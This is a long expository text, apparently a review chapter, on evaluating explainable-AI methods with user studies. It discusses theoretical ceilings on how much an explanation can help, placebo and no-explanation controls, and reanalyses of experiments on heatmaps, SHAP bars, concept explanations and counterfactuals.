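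Researchers can run a pilot without explanations to estimate how much an explanation could improve people's decisions before building one or recruiting the full sample. They compare participants' scores on a set of messages with a ceiling estimated from labelled data. If participants in the pilot had scored 62% against a ceiling of 80%, an explanation could have raised their score by up to 18 points, and the full study would have been much more informative.

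The behavioural value can exceed the theoretical value if people start below the prior-only score. Suppose participants score 50% because they wrongly believe complaints are rare, and an explanation raises their score to 75%. That gain of 25 points is larger than the theoretical 20, but telling participants how common complaints are could have provided 10 of the 25 points. Guo, Ustun and Hullman treat such a result as a sign of poor task design.

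Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, tested whether pointing people to information they are missing helps. In a preregistered experiment, 421 crowdworkers estimated the prices of 12 houses, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. The researchers labeled two of the six facts about each house "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so the AI could use them but people couldn't interpret them. Some participants saw SHAP scores. Others saw the same scores with highlights on the features that gave the AI's estimate information that people's own estimates lacked.

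The AI's advice reduced the average error by 6.9 percentage points with the highlights, 5.9 with SHAP alone and 6.0 without an explanation. The highlights therefore improved on unexplained advice by only 0.9 points, even though the task was designed to suit them.

The evidence for choosing a model by its complementary value is weaker. A second AI was about as accurate as the first but did not use the disguised facts, so it should have helped less. Averaged across the explanation conditions, it helped by 6.0 points and the first AI by 6.2. But with the highlights, the second AI helped by only 5.3 points. If the groups were similar in size, it helped more than the first AI on average in the other two conditions (about 6.3 points compared with 5.9).

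### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

Most explanation methods calculate the explanation from the input and the model's output. If *x* is the input, *ŷ* the output and *z* the explanation, then *z* = *E*(*ŷ*, *x*) for some fixed function *E*. An ideal reasoner who has *x* and *ŷ* could calculate *z*, so seeing it changes none of the probabilities:

*p*(*θ* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = *p*(*θ* | *x*, *ŷ*).

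The best action and its expected score therefore stay the same. If the reasoner can see everything the model used, the model's output adds nothing either. Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that the task determines the maximum gain, so switching to a different explanation method cannot raise it.

Anyone who expects such an explanation to help therefore assumes that people don't make ideal use of what they see, which is usually a safe assumption. Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total information value, which is the possible gain over using the prior alone. People's decisions after seeing the predictions contained only about 30%.

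*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) shows formally how a calculation can help a limited reasoner. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader can't use it until someone decrypts it. The paper's measure counts only the information that a reasoner can use with a given set of prediction methods, so by that measure decryption creates information. Highlighting may similarly help a person in a hurry. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study took about 17 seconds per review, and of those who said they used the highlights on beer reviews, 27% used them to read faster.

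A person also needs to know what a highlight means for the case. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng et al., 2022) argues that explanations derived from the model can help people predict its outputs, but that people must also bring some knowledge of the task to judge the case itself or spot the model's errors. A highlighted area on a prostate scan shows only what the model used, unless the person knows where the prostate is and how darkness relates to tumours. An explanation can avoid this requirement by stating something about the case directly, such as the probability that the model is right.

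### Reanalysing the sentiment experiment

Bansal and colleagues' full study had 1,626 participants and used beer reviews, book reviews and law-school admission questions. None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate than seeing only the AI's answer and confidence. On beer reviews and admission questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could already classify those reviews correctly.

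Guo, Ustun and Hullman calculated the behavioural value of each type of highlighting for the two review tasks. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The adaptive version highlighted words for both answers only when the classifier's confidence was low.

| Highlighting | Book reviews | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Words for the classifier's answer | +1 (0 to 2) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
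| Words for both answers | 0 (−1 to 1) | −2 (−3 to −1) |
| Adaptive | +1 (0 to 2) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Adaptive, with phrases a researcher chose | 0 (−1 to 1) | 0 (−1 to 1) |

They also estimated how much the highlights could help an ideal reasoner who already had people's answers. The gain was close to zero for every type except the first, on book reviews. They conclude that applying their framework beforehand would have predicted Bansal and colleagues' disappointing result.

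The estimate doesn't fully support that conclusion. Guo, Ustun and Hullman already knew the result when they did the analysis. More importantly, the estimate covers only the information in the highlights themselves. They say highlights can also help people get more from the text, and there was probably room for that. Because the reviews were unambiguous, a careful reader should have scored close to 100% on the beer reviews, about 11 points above the no-explanation control. So the highlights may have failed because they didn't help people read better.

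### An audit using a model's internal features

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also applied the framework to explanations of a model's internal workings. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally responding to one recognisable kind of text. Auditors might use these features to check whether a model learned from harmful data.

The researchers trained one language model on toxic internet comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test item, they chose one of the two models at random. The auditor saw a piece of text, the model's continuation, and one to five of the most important features, each with a short description. The auditor then decided whether to flag the model as toxic. Here the state was whether the model was trained on toxic comments, and the score was the auditor's accuracy.

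Another language model, Qwen3-14B, played the auditor in place of human participants and also wrote the feature descriptions. An ideal reasoner could have obtained about 96% of the theoretical value from the top three features, and further features added almost nothing. The simulated auditor gained nothing from one or two features, two points of accuracy from three, and four points from five. Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that the auditor overlooked information in the features and that training might help it use that information.

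The demonstration shows how to locate a failure, but the instructions could also explain the gap. They didn't mention that there were two models or how often each appeared. The auditor had to judge whether the model was "toxic/harmful", while the researchers scored whether it had trained on toxic comments. By the standard of Hullman and colleagues, the auditor had too little information for anyone to call its decisions poor. Also, only the prompt with features included an instruction for Qwen3-14B to act as a security analyst, which could account for some of the four-point gain.

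### When the ceiling is hard to know

The ceiling *R*(*X*) may be too low if the researchers' data leave out something people can use, such as something a doctor notices about a patient that isn't in the records. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest checking whether people's answers improve the ideal reasoner's predictions beyond what the recorded material allows. If they do, the researchers should include those answers when they calculate the ceiling. Guo, Wu and colleagues found this pattern with chest X-rays, where radiologists' reports and AI models' predictions each contained information the other lacked. The check can detect only knowledge that affected people's answers. If a doctor noticed a symptom but didn't know what to make of it, the estimated ceiling will still be too low.

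The scoring rule may also be unknown. In one of Guo, Ustun and Hullman's examples, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not ordering one always scores *ε*. The doctor should order a biopsy when the probability of disease is above *ε*. The researchers set *ε* to 0.5 for the demonstration, but a doctor worried about missing a cancer might use 0.1, which would change the value of the information.

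When the right threshold is unclear, one proposal is to calculate the theoretical value for every threshold from 0 to 1 and take the lowest. Over that full range, the minimum is always zero, because a doctor with a threshold of 0 orders a biopsy for every patient and can't benefit from any information. The method is useful only if researchers restrict it to thresholds that a real doctor might hold.

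A score can't capture some reasons for wanting an explanation. A reader of Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagined an AI that advises a student against studying physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, she might enrol in protest. Enrolling would raise her expected regret, but the explanation would have helped her act on her values. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the researchers have defined the decision wrongly.

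Even with a clear score, the ceiling is hard to estimate for text and images. No two reviews are the same, so a reasoner that memorised each one's label would appear to score 100%. Guo, Ustun and Hullman avoid this by grouping similar items, learning how common each label is within a group, and checking the result on held-out items. Grouping discards detail, so people who read the full text may beat the estimated ceiling. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend that user studies show participants the grouped material, but the participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment had read the original reviews.

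In the customer-message example, if the true ceiling were 90% rather than the estimated 80%, there would be 13 points to gain instead of three, and researchers who trusted the estimate might abandon a good task. A high score on held-back items shows that at least that score is achievable, but a low score may only mean that the estimation method missed something people can see. A large estimated gap is therefore good evidence that an explanation has room to help, while a small gap is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

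## Comparison conditions, from no explanation to placebo

An explanation can raise people's scores for reasons unrelated to its content. It usually comes with the model's answer, which may help by itself. It also takes time to read, so people may spend longer on the case, and it can make the model look more trustworthy, so they accept its answers more often. Researchers separate these effects by comparing several conditions, each of which adds one element.

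### A ladder of conditions

| Condition | What the participant sees | What the difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | The case | – |
| Output | The case and the model's answer | The effect of the answer |
| Placebo | The same, plus something that looks like an explanation but has no useful content | The effect of getting any explanation at all |
| Real | The same, with the real explanation instead of the placebo | The effect of the explanation's content |
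| Ideal | The same, with the best explanation of that type the researchers can make | What a better method could still add |

The output condition is the no-explanation control. If *B* is the average score in a condition, the total gain from giving people a model with explanations splits into three parts:

*B*(real) − *B*(alone) = [*B*(output) − *B*(alone)] + [*B*(placebo) − *B*(output)] + [*B*(real) − *B*(placebo)].

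Without the output condition, researchers cannot separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the explanation. If they include that condition but omit the placebo, they can measure the whole effect of the explanation, *B*(real) − *B*(output), but not how much of it comes from the content. The whole effect is enough for a company deciding whether to add explanations to a product, but a researcher who claims that a method finds the words that matter also needs to measure the content's contribution.

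The oracle heatmaps that Im and colleagues drew are an example of the ideal condition, which helps researchers tell whether a disappointing result comes from a poor method or from how people use that type of explanation.

Everything else has to stay the same across conditions, including the items, the model and any display of its confidence. Reading time is harder to hold constant. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, participants who read two similar reviews with each item took 14.4 minutes on average, while those who saw the model's answer and a statement of its accuracy took 8.3. A placebo of similar length to the real explanation takes about as long to read, so it controls for reading time, which the output condition cannot do.

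Some tasks, such as judging which of two models is better, have no "alone" condition because participants can't do them without seeing something the models produced. For these tasks, the first comparison condition shows only the models' outputs.

### The model's answer without an explanation

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) compared people working alone, people who saw a model's prediction, and people who saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanations were short rules from the Anchor method. Half of the 300 crowdworkers judged from census data whether a person had a high income, and the other half judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. Each participant judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

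On the income task, people were more accurate than the control group when they saw a prediction (p < .01) and when they saw a prediction with an explanation (p < .001). Those two groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = .28), so the smaller p-value is not evidence that the explanations added anything. On the reoffending task, none of the groups differed significantly. People working alone were already right 63.7% of the time and the model about 69%, so its predictions could not help much.

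Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only group, they could reasonably have concluded that explanations improve decisions. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could still have missed a small benefit.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for the same pattern in a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023. (Some later papers wrongly give 370 as the number of studies.) Every experiment had to report the performance of people alone, of the AI alone and of the two together. The meta-analysis uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation of the two groups, with a correction for small samples.

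People working with an AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). Neither result depended significantly on whether the AI gave an explanation.

The AI's score alone is therefore a useful reference line, and measuring it requires no participants. In the hotel-review experiment, the most accurate group was right 74.6% of the time and the model 87%, so every group would have done better by copying the model. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with an AI tended to beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46) and to fall short of the AI when it was better (*g* = −0.54). In one of their examples, people classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers who ran the bird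 experiment also ran one on fake hotel reviews, in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less emphasis on explanations. Their analysis only weakly supports that advice, because experiments did not need a no-explanation control to be included. The comparison is therefore partly between different experiments, some with explanations and some without, which may have differed in many other ways. Sampling error also could not account for 97.7% of the variation between effect sizes, so an average near zero could combine tasks where explanations help with tasks where they do harm.

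A reanalysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found a possible example. Explanations were associated with better combined performance when participants learned the correct answer after each case, and with worse performance when they didn't. Feedback might help people learn when an explanation indicates a reliable answer. The reanalysis has the same weakness, though, because it also compares different experiments. Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment is a counterexample. Its participants got feedback after every case, but only 4 of the 100 who saw explanations scored higher than the model, compared with 10 of the 100 who saw predictions alone.

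### How random highlighting raised accuracy

Lai and Tan added a placebo, a random heatmap, to their hotel-review experiment. The real heatmap shaded the ten words with the most weight in the model in darker or lighter blue. The random heatmap highlighted ten words chosen at random. Participants in all the groups below also saw the model's answer.

| Shown with the review and the model's answer | Accuracy | Answers followed |
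|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 61.9% | – |
| Random heatmap | about 69% | 73.4% |
| Two similar reviews | 69.7% | – |
| Real heatmap | 72.5% | 78.7% |
| Statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% | – |

The 69% figure comes from a reanalysis by Guo and colleagues in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They estimated that, compared with seeing only the review and the model's answer, real heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13) and random ones by 7 (3 to 10). Of the total gain of 21.4 points over working alone, about 11 therefore come from the model's answer, 7 from the presence of highlighting and 3 or 4 from highlighting the right words.

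The last part, the difference between real and random heatmaps, is the least certain. The reanalysis gives no interval for it, but the comparison also has two groups of 80 people, so the interval should be about as wide as the others and run from roughly zero to six or seven points.

Lai and Tan argue that people got useful information from the real heatmaps, because they followed the model significantly more often with them than with the random ones (p < .001). But people might also follow a model more often because its highlighting looks more convincing. Suppose someone follows a share *t* of the model's answers without any idea which are right. The model is right on 87% of reviews and there are only two possible answers, so

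accuracy = 0.87*t* + 0.13(1 − *t*).

Setting *t* = 0.787 for the real heatmap gives 71.2%, and *t* = 0.734 for the random one gives 67.3%. Both are within two points of the actual scores, and the 3.9-point gap between them is about as large as the gap in the experiment. So the whole advantage of the real heatmap could come from persuading people to follow a mostly correct model.

If the heatmap had helped people judge individual answers, they should have followed correct answers more often than incorrect ones. People in every group did so to some extent, but the difference was statistically significant with the random heatmap (p = .015) and not with the real one. Lai and Tan did not test the two differences against each other, so this result does not show that random heatmaps are better. It also does not support the idea that the real heatmap helped people spot errors.

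Other uninformative additions had a similar effect. Lai and Tan told some participants that the model was only 50% accurate, which would be no better than guessing between two answers. These participants followed the model more often than those told nothing about its accuracy. When Lai and Tan added that the model was correct 5 out of 10 times, the increase mostly disappeared.

Lai and Tan always showed the random heatmap with the model's answer, so it measures how far highlighting makes people accept an answer they can see. It cannot explain the results for groups that saw highlighting without an answer. For those groups, Lai and Tan used one colour for all highlighted words, whichever answer the words supported, to avoid revealing the model's answer. Accuracy was slightly but significantly higher than for people working alone. No group saw random highlighting without the answer, so the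 gain may have come from which words were highlighted or just from more careful reading.

### When people with random explanations beat chance

When people can solve a task only with an explanation, those who see random explanations should score at chance. If they score higher, something else on the screen is helping them. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, encountered this problem in an experiment with 796 crowdworkers.

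Each participant saw ten Airbnb listings. For each listing, the screen showed two models' price predictions, the error of each, and two bar charts of the features that supposedly mattered most. Participants chose which model they thought would be more accurate on new listings. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The test listings were all in New York, so the New York model was always the right choice.

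The bars showed SHAP scores, the weights of a simple regression model (ridge or lasso), or random weights. Some participants saw "dense" data, with 19 numeric features such as the number of bedrooms. Others saw "sparse" data, with eight more features, most of them categories such as the type of room.

| Bars | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
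| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

The random bars contained no information, yet people who saw them on sparse data were right 60.2% of the time. If the eight groups were about equal in size, each gave around 1,000 answers, far too many for luck to explain a score ten points above chance. Always choosing the model on the left wouldn't explain it either, because the order was random.

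Dinu and colleagues suspect that the displayed errors influenced participants' choices. The instructions warned that the model with the lower error on one listing might not be better in general, but participants with no other useful information may have picked it anyway. Always picking that model gives the right answer for five of the ten dense items and six of the ten sparse ones, and the random groups scored almost exactly 50% and 60%. Dinu and colleagues call this speculation and say it needs a separate experiment.

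On sparse data, SHAP appears to add 19.5 points when compared with guessing, but only 9.3 when compared with random bars. On dense data, it leads random bars by 3.1 points. People shown ridge bars did 13.5 points worse on sparse data than people shown random bars, perhaps because the ridge bars drew their attention away from a cue that happened to work.

The experiment had no no-explanation control, a group that sees the predictions and errors but no bars, which would have tested the suspicion directly. If that group had also scored about 60% on sparse data, the cue would have to be somewhere other than the bars. Researchers can also prevent the problem by balancing the items, as Hase and Bansal did, so that a participant who follows any single visible cue scores 50%. With only ten items, changing one item moves a strategy's score by ten points.

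The SHAP and ridge bars described different pairs of models, which further weakens the comparison between them. On sparse data, the two SHAP models had accuracy scores of 0.65 and 0.29 on the test listings, and the two ridge models had scores of 0.61 and 0.46. The much wider gap between the SHAP models may have made the better one easier to pick out, regardless of what the bars showed.

### Making a good placebo

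A placebo should match the real explanation in format, length and tone, so that only the useful content is missing. There are two main ways to make one.

One way to make a placebo explanation is to write text that sounds like an explanation but tells people nothing new. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, did this for a task about Social Security, the US public pension. Participants chose the age at which a hypothetical person should start claiming to get the most money over their lifetime. For someone who should wait until 70, the useful explanation was that people with long lifespans should file later to increase their monthly payments. The placebo was that "filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run", which was true, but the screen already showed the optimal age.

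Placebo explanations are hard to match in length to useful ones. In one published example, the placebo has 33 words and the useful explanation has 19. The placebo is also vaguer, so participants may notice that it is uninformative.

The other way to make placebos is to shuffle the real explanations among the items. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) did this with short texts explaining forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. It used a *derangement*, a shuffle in which no item keeps its own explanation. An ordinary shuffle leaves an average of one item with its own explanation, however many items there are. Only about 37% of shuffles leave none, so researchers should reshuffle until nothing matches. The placebos then have the same format, length and style as the real explanations, because they are the same texts.

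When a shuffled explanation supports a positive rating but appears beside a negative one, the mismatch is obvious, so it's safer to shuffle only among items for which the model gave the same answer. Researchers should also check shuffled explanations for names or numbers that don't appear in the new case. Highlighted words can't be transferred to another review, but researchers can keep the same set of scores and randomly reassign them to other words in the same review, preferably words of a similar kind. Otherwise the placebo may highlight "of" and "the" and look broken.

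Shuffled explanations can still teach people about the model in general. If most of them mention last week's electricity use, readers learn that the model relies on it, even though the details belong to another week. The difference between real and shuffled explanations therefore measures the value of matching each explanation to its case. Using random scores instead removes this general information too.

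Shymanski and colleagues think random, misleading or false explanations are generally unsuitable as a baseline. The concern is reasonable, because such explanations can make people perform worse. If random highlights lower people's scores below those of the no-explanation group, a real explanation can beat them without improving performance. Researchers can address this by also including a no-explanation control and checking whether the placebo itself changed performance.

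### Two experiments with both controls

The pension experiment had a no-explanation group, a placebo group and a useful-explanation group, with 63 people in each. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the optimal ages after each answer. The placebo and useful-explanation groups also saw their explanations. Everyone then did ten more scenarios without any help, for bonus pay.

| | No explanation | Placebo | Useful explanation |
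|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on the test, in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

Errors were significantly smaller with the useful explanations than with the placebos (by 0.53 years, p = .0025), but not significantly smaller than with no explanation (by 0.35 years, p = .073). The two results are compatible, because the placebo group's errors were 0.18 years larger than the no-explanation group's. That difference may be chance (p = .47), or reading empty text may have used up practice time, since everyone had 7.5 minutes for the ten scenarios.

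The placebo result is good evidence that the content of the useful explanations mattered, but it is less clear whether giving people these explanations is better than giving them none. Bonus pay, which fell by a quarter for each year of error and reached zero at four years, was significantly higher with useful explanations than with placebo (p = .0075) or no explanation (p = .036). So the comparison with no explanation depends partly on how the researchers score large errors.

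Lukassen and colleagues used the same three conditions, but their judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, instead of people. The same models had also written the explanations. The judges saw a forecast with its input data and SHAP scores, and estimated which of four bands its error fell into. They were right 45.0% of the time without a written explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with one written for another week. None of these differences was significant.

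The judges also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. It averaged 3.81 without a text, 3.95 with the real text and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having a text raised confidence regardless of its content, but the evidence that the placebo did so is borderline (p = .051, compared with p = .002 for the real text). The judges already had the SHAP scores that the texts described, so the texts could add little information. The experiment suggests a hypothesis about human readers that only an experiment on people can test.

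Another experiment by Lukassen and colleagues had no placebo, so its result is harder to interpret. They fed the forecasting model unseasonal figures for past electricity use, which made its forecasts unreliable. The judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a text and 15% with one. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the texts made bad numbers sound sensible. Without shuffled texts for comparison, however, any fluent text could have caused the drop.

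### Placebos and ratings

Participants in the pension experiment were about as satisfied with the AI that gave placebos as with the one that gave useful explanations. This was supported by an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin chosen by the researchers, here half a point on a seven-point scale (p = .048). The results were less clear for ratings of how much the explanations had helped participants understand, which neither differed significantly between the two AIs nor passed the equivalence test.

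Shymanski and colleagues also describe earlier placebo experiments on trust. Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested a system that recommended healthy choices, and found that placebo explanations raised people's trust in it as much as real ones did. But placebos don't always improve ratings. In an experiment by Bingjie Liu, they raised trust only when people believed the explanation came from a human. In the pension experiment, the placebo group was not significantly more satisfied with its practice than the group without explanations.

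People's expectations can change their ratings even when there is no AI to explain. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had people solve word puzzles with or without being told that an AI was adapting the difficulty to them, for example by analysing their webcam image. No AI was involved, and all the puzzles were equally difficult. In the first experiment, with 369 people, being told about the AI raised expectations of success. In the second, 100 people tried both conditions and rated their own performance higher when they believed an AI was supporting them. The supposed AI support had no significant effect on errors in either experiment.

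A placebo is therefore more important in studies that rely on ratings than in those that rely on accuracy, although random highlighting also raised accuracy in the hotel-review experiment.

### Are placebos deceptive or too easy to beat?

Some researchers may object to placebos because they deceive participants, though how much depends on the placebo. The pension texts were true, whereas a random heatmap is deceptive if its caption says the model relied on the highlighted words. Kosch and colleagues went further and told participants about an AI that didn't exist.

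Researchers can avoid most of the deception by telling all participants at the start that some of them will see explanations with no useful content, without saying who. This is similar to placebo trials of medicines, where patients don't know whether they are getting the drug. After the study, the researchers can tell participants which kind they saw. The warning may make people more sceptical than ordinary users, but it affects all the groups, so the comparison between them is still fair.

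The choice of control also depends on the harm a placebo explanation could do. A random heatmap could mislead a doctor who is treating a patient, while a wrong guess about an old hotel review harms nobody. When patients are at risk, researchers can use past cases with known outcomes or settle for the no-explanation control. Studies with expert participants can still use placebos. For example, researchers have shown random and irrelevant explanations to professional fraud analysts.

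Another objection is that placebos are unrealistically bad. Nobody would sell a product with random explanations, so beating them proves little. This objection is fair when a placebo is a study's only control, because the realistic alternative to an explanation is usually no explanation. It is weaker against placebos in general, because they have not been easy to beat. Random highlighting produced about two thirds of the gain from real highlighting in the hotel-review experiment, and random bars beat ridge bars on sparse Airbnb data. Empty explanations are also fairly realistic. A bank that explains a refusal by saying it considered the customer's income, age and credit history gives much the same kind of text as the pension placebo.

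Every extra condition needs more participants, so a small study may have room for only two. If it aims to show that explanations help people, the model's output alone is the better comparison. If other studies have already established that benefit and the question is whether the content of the explanations causes it, a placebo is the better comparison.

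## Designs for concepts, counterfactuals and internal features

Concept-based explanations, counterfactuals and explanations of internal features are harder to test than heatmaps, which mark a part of an image that anyone can see. A concept-based explanation labels a pattern inside the model with a word such as "striped", which readers may take to mean something else. A counterfactual is a claim about cause and effect. Explanations of internal features describe parts of the model that its users never see.

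### Reading, using and correcting concepts

Many methods name the patterns inside a model by running it on a separate set of images in which people have labelled the concepts, and the names depend heavily on which set is used. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, named 123 neurons of one scene classifier using two different image sets, and 60 of the neurons got very different names. One neuron was named "pool table" using the first set and "horse" using the second. A participant who knows what a horse is can therefore still be misled by the label about what the neuron detects. Researchers can check for this by asking participants which new images contain the concept and comparing their answers with the images in which the method detects it.

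Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how many concepts people can handle, in a study with 125 participants. Three groups of crowdworkers looked at ten images and ticked the concepts each image contained, from a list of 8, 16 or 32 depending on the group. Each concept had a weight for each of four possible scenes. In one of the paper's examples, a bed adds 4.2 to the score for "bedroom" and a coffee table subtracts 1.5. The screen added up the weights as participants ticked concepts. Participants then guessed which scene the model had predicted. A fourth group saw example images of each scene instead of concepts.

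| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the image that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Correct predictions of the model's output | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts. The evidence for that limit is mostly participants' preferences: 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Participants predicted about as accurately with 32 concepts as with 8, and nobody did the task with more than 32. The recognition score counts only concepts that are in the image, so a participant who ticked every box would get 100%. A better measure would also count the absent concepts that participants tick.

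Because the screen showed a running total, the experiment did not test whether people can use the weights without one. To test that, researchers could hide the total and ask participants which of two changes to the room would do more to make the model classify it as a bedroom.

A *concept bottleneck model* predicts a list of concepts and then works out its answer from that list alone, so a user can correct a mistake in the list and get a new answer. Researchers can easily simulate this by replacing the model's concepts with the correct labels from the dataset, but this assumes that people make no mistakes. The scene experiment suggests how much that assumption matters. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only images for which a perfect set of ticks would lead to the model's output, so a participant who made no mistakes would have scored 100%, but participants actually scored about 64%.

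A study of concept correction needs real people to make the corrections. Researchers should compare the participants' final accuracy with that of the model without corrections, the model with simulated perfect corrections, and people who decide without the model. Counting how often participants change a correct concept to a wrong one is also useful. If even perfect corrections don't improve the answers, the problem is in how the model uses its concepts, and training users better won't solve it.

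### Unfamiliar images with known biases

With ordinary photographs, researchers rarely know for certain what a classifier relies on, so they can't tell whether a participant has described this correctly. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues solved this by generating their own images for *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022). Their dataset, Two4Two, contains images of two imaginary animals, each made of eight blocks. Peeky has one pair of legs tucked in towards the middle of its body, and Stretchy has that pair extended outwards.

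The researchers built in two biases. Colour was linked to the animal only in a narrow range of leg positions where the legs could not distinguish Stretchies from Peekies. In that range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, which helped a classifier tell them apart. Block shape was also linked to the animal, with Stretchies tending to have rounder blocks, but only where the legs already identified the animal. Background colour and posture were not linked to the animal.

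A classifier may ignore a bias in its training images, so Sixt and colleagues measured what theirs had learned. They changed one attribute at a time and ran the model again. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of its predictions, colour 7.1% and shape 3.9%. Bending the animal reversed 3.6%, almost as many as shape, but in no consistent direction. Changes to the legs explained 93% of the variation in the model's output, colour 75%, shape 31%, and background and bending close to zero. The right answer was therefore that legs, colour and shape are relevant and that background and bending are not, though shape was a fairly close call.

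Each participant saw 50 images in one of three arrangements:

- The *baseline* was a grid of ordinary examples in five columns, from those the model was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies.
- The *counterfactual* condition showed rows in which one animal gradually changed until the model's answer changed.
- The *concept* condition showed groups of images for five patterns that an algorithm had found inside the model, with the matching regions highlighted.

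The researchers generated the counterfactuals with the classifier itself, which maps an image *x* to a vector *z* = *φ*(*x*) and outputs *w*ᵀ*z* + *b*. Because *φ* is invertible, they could add *αw* to *z* and convert the result back into an image, *φ*⁻¹(*z* + *αw*). This changes the output by exactly *αw*ᵀ*w*.

Participants watched three short videos about the animals, machine learning and their type of explanation, and took a multiple-choice comprehension test after each one. Anyone who failed could study the material again, but a second failure ended their participation. Participants then judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the model and wrote a reason for each answer. In a preliminary study with 50 people, only 49% of the 43 whose answers counted had spotted the colour bias, which confirmed that the baseline left room for improvement.

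The main study had 240 participants, of whom the researchers kept 192. Guessing would give 50%.

| Correct answers | Baseline | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
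| Overall | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals did not significantly improve overall accuracy (p = .44). They helped participants find the colour bias but led more of them to conclude wrongly that the background mattered. Sixt and colleagues attributed this error to the images, where the background also changed slightly when the animal did. Of the 21 participants who mentioned noticing this, 12 concluded that the background mattered. A developer searching for hidden biases might accept some false alarms in order to find the colour bias more often, but overall accuracy does not show this trade-off.

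The concept group did worse than guessing on every attribute, so the display misled people. Some participants said they had expected only the legs to be highlighted if the legs mattered, but the highlighting covered the whole animal. A highlighted region can't show whether the model used the colour, shape or position of its contents. Sixt and colleagues had predicted this weakness and designed the images to expose it, so the result applies best to problems where several attributes occupy the same region.

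The exclusions make the comparison between counterfactuals and the baseline less certain. After reading the written answers, the researchers excluded people who had seriously misunderstood the task or pasted the same text repeatedly. They removed 9 of the 80 people in the baseline group, 18 in the counterfactual group and 21 in the concept group. If these were mostly weak performers, removing them raised the counterfactual average more than the baseline average. The small overall advantage of counterfactuals might then disappear with everyone included. It is safer to test comprehension before participants see the explanations being compared.

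Participants have no prior knowledge of invented animals, and a few minutes of training makes everyone equally expert. But the task leaves out much of what makes real biases hard to find. Participants chose from a list of five attributes, whereas someone inspecting a real classifier has to think of the attribute first. A radiologist's knowledge might help with that search, or suggest a plausible but wrong answer. Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that fails on Two4Two would probably fail on natural images with similar overlaps. That is reasonable, but a success on Two4Two would be weaker evidence about natural images than a failure.

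### Prototypes and heatmaps

A prototype-based model classifies an image by comparing parts of it with small patches from its training images. It might explain its choice by showing that a bird's wing looks like the wing in a training photograph. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) used *HIVE*, their framework for testing visual explanations with people, to compare two such models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with two heatmap methods, GradCAM and BagNet. They ran 19 studies with 50 crowdworkers each.

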